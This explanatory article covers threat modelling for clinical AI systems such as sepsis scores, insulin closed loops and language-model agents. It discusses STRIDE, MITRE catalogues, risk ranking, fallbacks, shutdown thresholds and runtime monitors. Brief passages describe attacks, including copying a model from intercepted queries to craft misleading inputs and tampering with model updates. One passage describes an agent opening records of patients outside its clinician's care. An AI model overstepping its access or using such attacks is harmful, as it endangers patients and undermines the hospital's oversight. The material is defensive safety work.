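# Threat modelling for clinical AI systems and matching responses to threat types

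## Clinical AI systems and how they can fail

A clinical AI system is a machine-learning model together with the sensors, records, software and staff through which it affects a patient's care. The model is a program trained on past examples to turn data about a patient into an output, such as a probability, a dose or a paragraph of text. A threat is anything, accidental or deliberate, that could make such a system harm patients. Threat modelling means identifying and recording what could go wrong, where, who might cause it and what the effect would be. Its aim is to decide in advance what staff should do when a system goes wrong, including whether they should switch it off.

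### Four kinds of system

Some strokes come from a clot in one of the brain's large arteries, and brain tissue keeps dying until a doctor removes or dissolves the clot. A stroke classifier searches a CT scan of the head for a blocked artery and, if it finds one, alerts the stroke team, often before a radiologist has opened the scan. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the software mainly changes which patient comes first.

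The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk score that runs on the electronic health record. Sepsis is organ damage that follows from an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each adult in the emergency department or on the wards from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold raises an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. By the vendor's count, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

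An automated insulin system delivers insulin without anyone approving each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a physiologic closed-loop device, meaning one that combines a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, the part that delivers the drug or energy. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) also covers ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen and infusion pumps that control blood pressure. The guidance does not deal with machine learning specifically, but the automation hazards it describes still apply, including flaws in the algorithm and automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's information without checking it.

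The fourth system is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. In a clinic, it may draft a visit note for the doctor to correct and sign. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that its fluent text can omit a critical alternative diagnosis or sound more certain than the evidence allows. A language model can also work as an agent, which plans several steps and uses other software to carry them out. It might, for example, order a blood test or change a medication list. For agents, Baydili and colleagues call for further safeguards, including limited permissions and a way to pass the case to a person.

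### From the patient to the treatment

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A nurse measures his blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and the laboratory counts his blood cells. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists such data among the Epic model's inputs, along with age, diagnoses, medications and nurses' assessments. Any of these inputs can be wrong from the start, as when a loose finger clip gives a false oxygen level. Some errors affect certain patients more than others. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite evidence that pulse oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and a model that uses those readings inherits the error.

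The results then travel over the hospital network, where a message can arrive late, in the wrong units or under another patient's number. The record stores the results under codes, which can change. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. A machine-learning model depends on stored codes in the same way as this hand-written rule did.

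Next the model computes a score, which may not mean the same thing at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare, although every site had already tuned the model to its own past patients. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases without any component being broken.

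An accurate risk score can still fail to help a patient if the clinician misses or misjudges the alert it triggers. After a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, and a useful alert in such a list is likely to be missed. Clinicians who do see an alert may trust it too much or too little. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly protect them. Frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to trust alerts too little. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 sepsis alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

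The last step is action, where someone must order the antibiotic and someone must give it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin stress that even correct output can do harm at this step, for instance when a screening model refers more patients than the clinic can see.

Errors can also stop at any point before they harm a patient. In 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers judged a language model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse event that the investigators attributed to the tool. Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who report both results, rightly distinguish harmful output from harm to patients.

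No one knows how often the whole chain ends in injury. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 adverse events for 36 devices in reports to the FDA: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The injury rate cannot be calculated from these reports because they do not show how many times clinicians used the devices without incident. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) also found important fields blank in many of the 943 reports it examined.

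### Faults and attacks

Computer engineers have a standard vocabulary for such chains. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the moment when a system's service departs from correct service. The error is the part of the system's state that may lead to the failure, and the fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant, as it did in the amiodarone alert. The alert applied only to patients who had been on the drug for at least a year, so the mismatch of codes had no visible effect for the first twelve months.

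Avižienis and colleagues count malicious acts as one class of fault. The ordinary distinction between accidental faults and deliberate attacks is still worth keeping, even though both often depend on the same vulnerability, their term for a weakness inside the system that lets something outside do damage. If an insulin controller accepts glucose readings without checking whether they are plausible, a failing sensor or an intruder sending false readings can mislead it. In either case the patient's blood sugar falls, and the nurse at the bedside may be unable to tell which was the cause.

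Attackers can adapt to defences, whereas accidental faults do not. An attacker may wait for the night shift and disable the backup as well. A second glucose sensor of another make therefore protects well against a fault in the first, but poorly against someone who controls the channel that carries both signals. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail from past records, but past records are much less useful for predicting what an attacker will try next. Replacing a faulty sensor ends the fault, but restarting a system after an attack may expose it to the attacker again.

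### Wrong, missing and late output

Whatever its cause, a failure reaches clinicians in one of three forms. The output can be wrong, meaning that it arrives on time and looks normal but has false content. It can be missing, or it can be late, meaning that it is correct but arrives too late to help. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four sites studied by Wong and colleagues, correct sepsis alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before the first sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. But the lower quartile was zero, so about a quarter of those alerts gave staff no extra time.

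Wrong output tends to go unnoticed because a wrong score looks the same as a right one, and nobody can mark it as wrong until the patient's outcome is known. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed one sepsis system in which the confirmed diagnosis typically reached the data 3 to 14 days after the prediction. The paper also describes a failure that the usual checks can miss, in which a model loses calibration but keeps its discrimination. A model has good discrimination if it ranks patients who will fall ill above those who will not, and good calibration if about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk do fall ill. If every patient's risk comes out too low but the ranking is unchanged, fewer patients cross the alert threshold, and a test of discrimination does not detect the problem.

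Users usually notice missing output when they are waiting for it, such as when a score column is empty or a pump sounds an alarm. But no one waits for an alert about a patient who may not need one. The amiodarone alert kept firing for patients whose records held the old code, but not for those who had started the drug since. This continued until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to use the alert in a demonstration. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts never appeared. The upgrade that produced the mammogram reminders instead caused too many alerts, about 1.24 million where the researchers' model predicted some 381,000, and users complained at once. In a small and unrepresentative survey, 24 of 29 chief medical information officers said they had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, which reveal excess alerts well but missing ones poorly.

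When a language model leaves something out of a note, the omission can be hard to notice because the note still reads fluently. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* tested a language-model agent on 300 patient charts. In 22 of them, the agent missed an event because it failed to extract the information it needed. In 6, it raised a false alarm over a dose it had got wrong or made up. A reader of its output would have had to check the charts to notice either kind of error.

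### Counting the errors

An alert that either fires or does not can be wrong by missing a case or raising a false alarm, and three proportions describe how common these errors are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not fire. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The table applies the University of Michigan rates reported by Wong and colleagues to 10,000 encounters.

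| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 246 out of 410, or 60%, and specificity is 7,960 out of 9,590, or 83%. The positive predictive value is 246 out of 1,876, or only 13%, because so many patients don't have sepsis that even a modest false alarm rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. This effect is stronger for rarer conditions. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had a higher specificity than the Oregon site (96% against 88%) but a lower positive predictive value (20% against 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

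The table also leaves out some missing output. On the developer's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert catches about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

### Safe states and fallbacks

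When a system fails, or staff suspect that it has, it should enter its safe state, the condition in which the patient is in the least danger. A fallback is whatever then takes over from the AI, whether a simple rule, an older mode of the device or a clinician. The FDA uses the narrower term "fallback mode" for closed-loop devices. According to the definition reproduced by RegDesk, a regulatory-affairs firm, a device enters this mode or state when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

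The safe state for the sepsis score is close to "off", because doctors and nurses can recognize sepsis without it, as they did before the model existed. They would lose the earlier warning in cases the alert would have caught, a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site. That loss matters, but a hospital can accept it for a day while someone investigates a suspicious score.

A patient with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, so stopping an insulin pump can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. But if the pump keeps adjusting the dose based on a falsely high glucose reading, it may deliver a fatal overdose. It is safer to stop the automatic adjustment and keep the pump running at a rate that a clinician set beforehand. Similarly, staff can turn off the function that adjusts a ventilator's oxygen, but someone or something must keep moving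 air into the patient's lungs. Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping it is enough to protect people, and fail-operational if it has to keep performing its essential function after a fault.

The other two examples differ from the sepsis score mainly in what happens when they are stopped. Without the stroke classifier, radiologists go back to reading scans in the usual order, which is tolerable as long as the hospital has not cut its night staff because it had the software. A language model that only drafts notes can be stopped safely at any time, but if an agent is stopped after cancelling a patient's old prescription and before entering the new one, the patient is left with neither.

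Avižienis and colleagues distinguish an outage, which results from a failure, from a shutdown, in which an authorized person halts the service on purpose. An off switch can only produce a shutdown. It doesn't ensure that the fallback works, and the threat may already have affected the fallback too. If the glucose sensor is faulty, a nurse who uses its readings to dose insulin by hand repeats the controller's mistake. If ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) has taken down the hospital's network, the sepsis score is already unavailable, and so are the records and laboratory results that doctors would use instead. No single off switch suits every threat, because the right response depends on what the patient needs from the system in the meantime and what the threat has left working.

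## How a threat model of a clinical AI system is built

The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), by the non-profit research organization MITRE and the medical device consortium MDIC, came out of training courses that the FDA funded. It prescribes no single method but organizes the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did that well enough.

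Manufacturers have a regulatory reason to model threats. The FDA's current guidance is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agency expects threat modelling from companies that apply to market a device. A hospital still needs its own threat model. Vendors' risk assessments are generally not public, as Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) point out in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*. Much of what can go wrong also lies in the hospital's own network, laboratory and staff.

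An invented hospital that runs a sepsis score on its electronic record can serve as the example.

### Drawing the system

The team starts with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or organization outside the software, such as a nurse or a vendor. A process is a running program that handles data, a data store holds data, and a data flow is the path data take between elements.

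In the invented hospital, bedside monitors, nurses and the laboratory's computer send data to an interface program. The program converts their messages and writes them to the record, which is a data store. Every 15 minutes the scoring program reads the record, applies the model file from a second store, and writes back a score. An alerting program compares the score with the threshold and sends a message to a nurse's phone. Two slower flows are easy to forget: the vendor sends new versions of the model, and an analyst collects old scores and confirmed diagnoses to check the model's accuracy.

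Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that are not equally trusted. One separates the interface program from the bedside and laboratory equipment, because many people can touch the equipment. Another lies between the vendor and the model store. A third lies between the record and the scoring program, which different departments run, and a fourth lies where alerts pass from the hospital's servers to staff phones.

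The boundaries a team draws between zones determine which threats it will look for. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, modelled a healthcare system that collects blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings from patients at home. They divided it into six zones and examined only the elements that exchange data across a boundary. Labelled training data cross a boundary on the way to the team that trains the model, so they looked for threats there. They drew no boundary between training the model and tuning it because they assumed that the organization's procedures protect that step, so they listed no threats to the flow between the two. If such an assumption is false, the finished list won't show it, so a team should write down why it trusts each zone.

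### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a method from Microsoft named after the initials of six categories of threat. For each element of the diagram, the team considers the categories that can apply to it.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or component | An intruder's computer poses as the laboratory's |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | Someone lowers patients' temperatures on their way to the model |
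| Repudiation | Denying an action that no log can prove | Nobody can show who raised the alert threshold |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see them | Someone copies patient data on their way to the model |
| Denial of service | Stopping or slowing a service | A flood of requests delays the scores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | An account meant only for viewing scores can change the threshold |

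All six STRIDE threats can apply to a process. A data store is open to tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service, and a data flow to the same threats except repudiation. An external entity is open only to spoofing and repudiation. How the AI model is drawn therefore affects which threats the team considers. Jaal and Bahsi criticize earlier studies that drew a model in use as an external entity, because this leaves out tampering with the model. They drew the hospital's model storage as a data store, so they had to consider that someone might replace or steal a model.

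Their full diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. They focused on the 4 processes, 1 data store and 9 data flows that involve machine learning, and found 18 threats there. Ten are conventional, such as theft of patient data, and eight are adversarial, meaning they exploit how a model learns or responds to its inputs.

Putting both kinds of threat in one diagram mainly helps the team see how one can enable the other. Someone who intercepts the flow from the record to the model steals patient data, which is a conventional threat. The same person can also use the intercepted questions and answers to build a copy of the model, then test altered inputs on the copy until one produces a wrong answer.

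Jaal and Bahsi had no complete list of real threats to compare theirs with, so they did a more modest check and asked four experts from their own professional networks to review it. The experts agreed that the listed threats were relevant but that the list missed others, including insiders, human error and physical attacks.

STRIDE has a larger gap for clinical use, because it deals with what people do to a system. Jaal and Bahsi's diagram contains a process that watches for drift, a change over time in a model's data or in how those data relate to the outcome. Their method covers attacks on that process, but drift itself fits none of the six categories. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, the FDA wants risk assessments to include both intentional and unintentional risks. The sepsis team therefore checks its diagram a second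 time for failures that involve no attacker. A monitor may keep sending the same blood pressure reading, the laboratory may change the code for white cell counts, or the hospital may begin to admit older and sicker patients.

### What attackers have done before

A STRIDE list depends on which threats the participants can imagine. MITRE maintains two public catalogues that can supplement it. ATT&CK describes attacks on computer systems in general and sorts them into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those aims. For example, logging in with a stolen password is a technique for the tactic of getting into a network. In October 2026, the part on business networks listed 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

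ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI. Its July 2026 data list 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. An attacker can do some of this preparation offline, where the hospital cannot notice it.

Each technique is also labelled feasible, demonstrated or realized, according to the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE updates the catalogue every month and that users can now filter it by this label.

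In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) used both catalogues to connect past attacks on healthcare with clinical AI. They identified 25 hacker groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns that had targeted healthcare organizations. For these 44 entities, they drew 1,214 records from ATT&CK covering 2017 to 2024, each of which pairs an entity with a technique it used. The records include 333 different techniques. They also selected 679 vulnerabilities relevant to healthcare from a US government list of 1,590 software vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the 679, 188 are linked to ransomware.

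They then gave 42 techniques top priority. A technique qualified if at least ten entities used it, if at least six used it and ATT&CK listed no more than two kinds of data for detecting it, or if it was linked to a vulnerability that ransomware gangs exploit. Ready-made detection rules exist for 12 of the 42. The list includes breaking in through internet-facing software, used by 15 entities, and logging in with valid accounts, used by 12. Logins with valid accounts are hard to spot because they look like ordinary staff activity in the logs.

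To extend the results to AI, Rahi and colleagues assigned the techniques to five attack surfaces, the parts of a clinical AI system that an attacker might reach. They discuss three in detail: the health records and training data, the interface through which other programs query the model, and the supply chain that delivers the model to the hospital. MITRE publishes 33 links between ATT&CK techniques and ATLAS. The researchers matched the remaining techniques by comparing tactics, and they say these matches are weaker.

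They conclude that clinical AI faces the same attackers that already target hospital networks. This is plausible, since someone with an administrator's password may reach the model store as easily as the billing system. But the study does not show that any of the 44 entities has attacked a clinical AI system. If a group had targeted at least one healthcare organization, the researchers counted every technique that ATT&CK lists for that group, so some records may concern victims in other industries. The study also treats MITRE's links as stronger evidence than they are. One link, for example, only connects two catalogue entries about attackers who search technical publications for information on a victim.

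Some of the trends need similar care. The study reports that techniques for getting into a network fell from 9% of recorded use to zero, although every intruder must first get in. Its dates are based on when MITRE documented each group, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They put techniques for avoiding detection at 15% to 20% of use in their results but above a quarter in their discussion. They used an older version of ATT&CK that treated these techniques as a single category, which MITRE later split in two, according to the April edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). The sepsis team can reasonably use the study to decide to check internet-facing software and staff passwords first, but not to estimate how likely an attack on the score is.

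### Ranking the threats

A team cannot deal with every threat at once, and many hospitals already rank risks by failure mode and effects analysis. For each step in a process, the team lists the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects, and gives each one three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (*O*) runs from 1 for a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases to 10 for one in more than 5%. Severity (*S*) runs from no effect to catastrophe. Lack of detectability (*D*) rises as the failure becomes harder to notice, and reaches 10 if staff would catch it at most 20% of the time. The product is the risk priority number:

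*RPN* = *O* × *S* × *D*

Mercolli and colleagues borrowed the method from radiation oncology and tried it on a simple imaging process, in which a model marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians decide what to do. Hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 because it is rare and obvious. Lack of robustness, meaning that small changes in the input can make the model fail, has the highest score in the analysis, 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, because the researchers assume that a hospital knows nothing about the model's robustness and might not notice a missed tumour. An unsuitable input scores only 30 because they expect the resulting output to look wrong.

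The hospital then changes the process and scores it again. If a careful second reading cut the fragile model's detectability score from 10 to 2, the product of its scores would drop from 240 to 48. That improvement is real only if physicians catch the model's errors. Biased advice misled clinicians in the randomized study, which is a reason to test whether they do before lowering the score.

The next table applies the method to five threats to the sepsis score. The threat scores are invented, but a real hospital's first scores would also largely be guesses.

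| Threat | *O* | *S* | *D* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients change and risks come out too low | 5 | 5 | 7 | 175 |
| A new laboratory code hides white cell counts from the model | 4 | 5 | 8 | 160 |
| A monitor keeps sending the same blood pressure | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Someone tampers with a model update | 1 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Ransomware takes down the record and the laboratory system | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

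The scores are ordinal, so they rank threats without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplication treats it that way. Suppose the team raises the two highest severities by one point, from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10. All five threats keep their order of severity, but the tampered update now scores 81 and overtakes the stuck monitor at 80. A ranking that depends on such an arbitrary choice is a poor basis for spending money. The occurrence scale also compresses differences in frequency, because its top score is ten times its lowest while the frequencies they represent differ by a factor of more than 500. Mercolli and colleagues themselves doubt whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful.

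Ransomware ranks last for a different reason. Everyone notices it at once, so its detectability score is 1. The method ranks easily detected threats lower even when detection does little to solve the problem, as in this case, where noticing the attack does not restore the laboratory results.

The occurrence score suits deliberate attacks least of all. Mercolli and colleagues gave the fragile model a 3 for occurrence, assuming that nobody would attack it deliberately. If an attacker could make it fail at will, occurrence would be 10 and the product 800, with no change in the model. The sepsis team also cannot infer much from the absence of past tampering with updates, because one break-in at the vendor could send a tampered update to every customer on the same day.

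The exercise is still useful because it makes people from different departments explain how they think each failure would unfold. They should keep the three scores visible and look at every high-severity threat, even if the product of its scores is low. For attacks, they should replace the occurrence score with one judgement of how much access and skill the attack takes and another of whether anyone has carried it out. ATLAS's evidence labels help with the second judgement.

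### Giving each threat a signal and a response

For each threat it keeps on the list, the team names a sign that would reveal it and what staff would do in response. The stuck monitor shows up as a blood pressure that has not changed for hours. The software should treat that reading as missing while a nurse measures by hand, and it can keep scoring other patients. A new laboratory code shows up as a sudden fall in the share of patients with a white cell count. Until someone corrects the code, the software should withhold scores that need the missing value, and staff should know that a missing score does not mean low risk.

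Drift in the hospital's patients takes longer to detect, and the analyst sees it as too many confirmed cases among people with low scores. The hospital can warn users and adjust the threshold while it investigates. A digital signature that does not match the vendor's, or unexpected scores on a fixed set of test patients, signals a tampered update. The hospital should then stop using the score and keep the update file as evidence. Ransomware is obvious, and losing the score matters less than the hospital's other losses. Staff switch to paper procedures and telephone the laboratory.

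The playbook's last question is whether the team did a good enough job. To answer it, the team needs to test each pairing of threat and response. For example, it can block the white cell counts on a test copy of the system and check whether the signal appears and reaches the right person.

### Classifying threats by the response they need

The sepsis list has five entries, but a real list may have a hundred, and staff will also encounter failures that nobody listed. Staff need a taxonomy, which is a way to sort threats into classes that require similar responses. Existing taxonomies sort threats by cause, attacker or effect.

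Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, sort threats by cause. They list clinicians' overreliance on the output, the loss of old knowledge when a model is retrained, two forms of drift, and feedback loops. In a feedback loop, a sepsis score prompts treatment, the treatment changes the outcomes, and the model later learns from those outcomes. Sorting by cause helps identify repairs, but this list omits attackers and outages. The paper also proposes yellow, orange and red alerts for investigation, recalibration and rollback to an earlier version of the model, respectively. An alert colour based on how far performance has fallen is not enough to choose the response, because if a faulty sensor caused the fall, the earlier version will read the same false data. The proposal does include a human review of the cause before the final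 decision, and that review is the hardest part.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sort threats by attacker and consider each attacker's motive, knowledge and capability. They cover five groups: patients, healthcare practitioners, providers of machine-learning services, outside organizations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. A patient might give false information to move up a waiting list for surgery, while a practitioner can also query the model and choose what data it receives. Sorting threats this way helps a hospital decide whom to give access to, but it is less useful during an incident, when staff rarely know who is responsible, and it leaves out accidents. The research they surveyed is also uneven, with 43.8% of studies dealing with inputs altered to fool a model and only 8.2% with attacks on availability. Only 2% concerned the prediction of disease risk, the category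 closest to a sepsis score.

The effects column in Mercolli and colleagues' analysis is an example of the third approach. It lists effects ranging from missing or faulty data to faulty output and harm to the patient, which shows how serious the consequences can be. But "faulty AI output" can come from a broken computer, which needs a repair, a fragile model, which calls for a different model, or an unsuitable input, which calls for better data.

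These gaps suggest that a taxonomy should record five attributes if staff will use it to choose a response. Only argument supports this suggestion, since none of these works tested whether a taxonomy improves how staff respond to incidents.

Speed of onset determines who can respond. A committee can deal with a risk score that worsens over six months, but if a false glucose reading could lead to an overdose within the hour, the device has to act before anyone arrives. Visibility determines whether the hospital must build a detector or can rely on complaints. A single detectability score is too crude because it doesn't show who sees the failure or whether they see it before the patient is harmed.

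Intent changes what staff should do after the first few minutes. If the cause was an attack, they have to preserve evidence, look for other parts of the system that the intruder reached, and close the way in before they restart the system. Staff often cannot tell at first whether an incident was an attack, so the taxonomy needs an "unknown" value for intent.

Staff also need to know which parts of the system they can still trust, because every response relies on some part of it. Rollback relies on the stored copy of the old model, which an intruder with write access to the model store may also have altered. Manual dosing relies on the glucose reading. If the classification covers only the broken part, staff have to work this out under pressure.

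The fifth attribute is whether the threat also affects the fallback. Mercolli and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that traces harm back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error. Suppose the model is wrong in 1 case in 100 and physicians miss 1 error in 10. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through in 1 case in 1,000. But if a corrupted laboratory result misleads both the model and the physician, the physician's check gives almost no protection and the rate approaches 1 in 100. Switching off the model would not restore that protection.

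## Choosing between warning, restriction, fallback and shutdown

A hospital that suspects a fault in its sepsis score has options between leaving it on and switching it off. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | The whole service | Protects patients only if the user reads the warning and can judge the output |
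| Abstain on one case | The service for all other patients | More work for staff, who may take a missing output to mean low risk |
| Allow recommendations only | The AI's advice | A person must approve every action, which takes time |
| Switch to a simpler rule or device mode | The essential function | Treatment fits the patient less closely |
| Hand over to a clinician | Treatment and judgement | Needs someone who is free, informed and in practice |
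| Disconnect entirely | Protection from anything the system might still do | Everything the AI contributed |

A warning is enough for a slow and mild fault, such as drift that has made all risk estimates slightly too low. It protects poorly against output that is plausible but wrong, because clinicians often follow bad advice even when they have the means to question it.

Restricting a system to recommendations matters for agents but makes no difference to a sepsis score, which only makes recommendations anyway. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing agents, proposes switching an agent that behaves abnormally to a read-only or search-only mode. In its clinical example, an agent tries to open the records of patients not assigned to its clinician. The software restricts the agent and blocks the route it used while someone investigates, so the clinician keeps part of the service. But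 a read-only mode is safe only if reading is harmless, so an agent that an attacker is using to steal records has to be disconnected from them.

The mode a device should switch to depends on what has failed. A patient-controlled analgesia pump delivers a painkiller into a vein and lets the patient request an extra dose by pressing a button. According to *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024), certain alarms make the pump drop to a "keep-vein-open" rate, the smallest flow that stops the needle from clotting. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) explains that after a power failure the same kind of pump should deliver nothing, because it can no longer track how much the patient has had. Even a planned pause is risky with a ventilator. Clinicians may stop one during surgery to take an X-ray, and the patient can suffer severe complications if nobody restarts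 it promptly, according to *A Medical Device Interoperability Case Study* by Arney, Goldman and colleagues. The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices adds that safe mitigations differ between patient groups, settings and workflows, so a fallback that works in intensive care may not work in an ambulance.

### When to stop

Whether to stop a system depends on how likely a fault is and on how the harm of continuing compares with the harm of stopping. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty. Let *W* be the expected harm while it works properly, *F* the harm while it is faulty, *B* the harm on the fallback and *S* the harm from the switch itself, such as orders that staff lose while they change procedures. Continuing causes an expected harm of *pF* + (1 − *p*)*W*, and stopping causes *B* + *S*. Stopping is therefore better when

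*pF* + (1 − *p*)*W* > *B* + *S*

which, solved for *p*, gives

*p* > (*B* + *S* − *W*) / (*F* − *W*)

Suppose the system harms 2 in every 1,000 patients when it works and 12 when it is faulty. The fallback harms 5, and switching to it harms 1 more. The threshold is then (5 + 1 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.4. The hospital should stop the system if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 40%, so it need not wait until a fault is more likely than not.

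If the fallback harms 20 patients instead of 5, the threshold becomes 19 / 10 = 1.9, which no probability can reach. Even a system that is certainly faulty does less harm than the fallback, so full shutdown is never right, and the hospital has to degrade the system instead, keeping its essential functions and giving up others. Full shutdown is also wrong for any other fault whose harm is below *B* + *S*. A fault that harmed 30 patients would lower the threshold to 19 / 28, or 0.68.

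Restriction can be better than both continuing and stopping. Suppose a restricted version of the system harms 3 patients if it works and 7 if it is faulty, including any harm caused by the change. The next table shows the expected harm of each option.

| Probability of a fault | Continue | Restrict | Stop, good fallback | Stop, poor fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 6 | 21 |
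| 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 6 | 21 |

With the good fallback, the hospital should continue below a probability of about 0.17, restrict between 0.17 and 0.75, and stop above 0.75. With the poor fallback, it should restrict at every probability above 0.17.

Stopping the system is harder to justify if the fault also affects the fallback. Suppose the good fallback harms 5 patients in normal conditions but 10 when the fault is in laboratory results that clinicians also use. The threshold for stopping when no restricted version is available then rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

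The length of the investigation also matters, because switching causes harm once, while the other harms accumulate. If the original figures describe one week and the investigation will take a single day, the threshold for stopping during that day is 1, so stopping is never worthwhile. If the hospital rehearsed the switch until it harmed only 0.1 patients, the threshold would fall to 0.37, and the hospital could justify stopping the system on weaker suspicion.

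Hospitals seldom know any of these harms precisely, and they have to revise *p* as evidence arrives. The inequality is still useful because it shows which number a decision depends on, often the quality of the fallback. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, argues that hospitals should have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triage, during an AI-related interruption. It finds no such duty in existing law on business continuity or on AI. The EU's AI Act says only that developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy such as backup plans.

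### Runtime monitors

When a device can hurt a patient within minutes, software has to detect the fault and trigger the response. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a working system and can restrict or stop it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module transfers control to the simple one when the system approaches the edge of its safe range. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces this design to a 2001 publication by the computer scientist Lui Sha. On a ventilator, a learned model might adjust the oxygen from minute to minute, and the monitor would switch to a fixed setting if the patient's oxygen level neared a limit.

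This design is useful for models that change often, because a vendor can retrain the model without repeating the safety argument if that argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that this benefit holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates.

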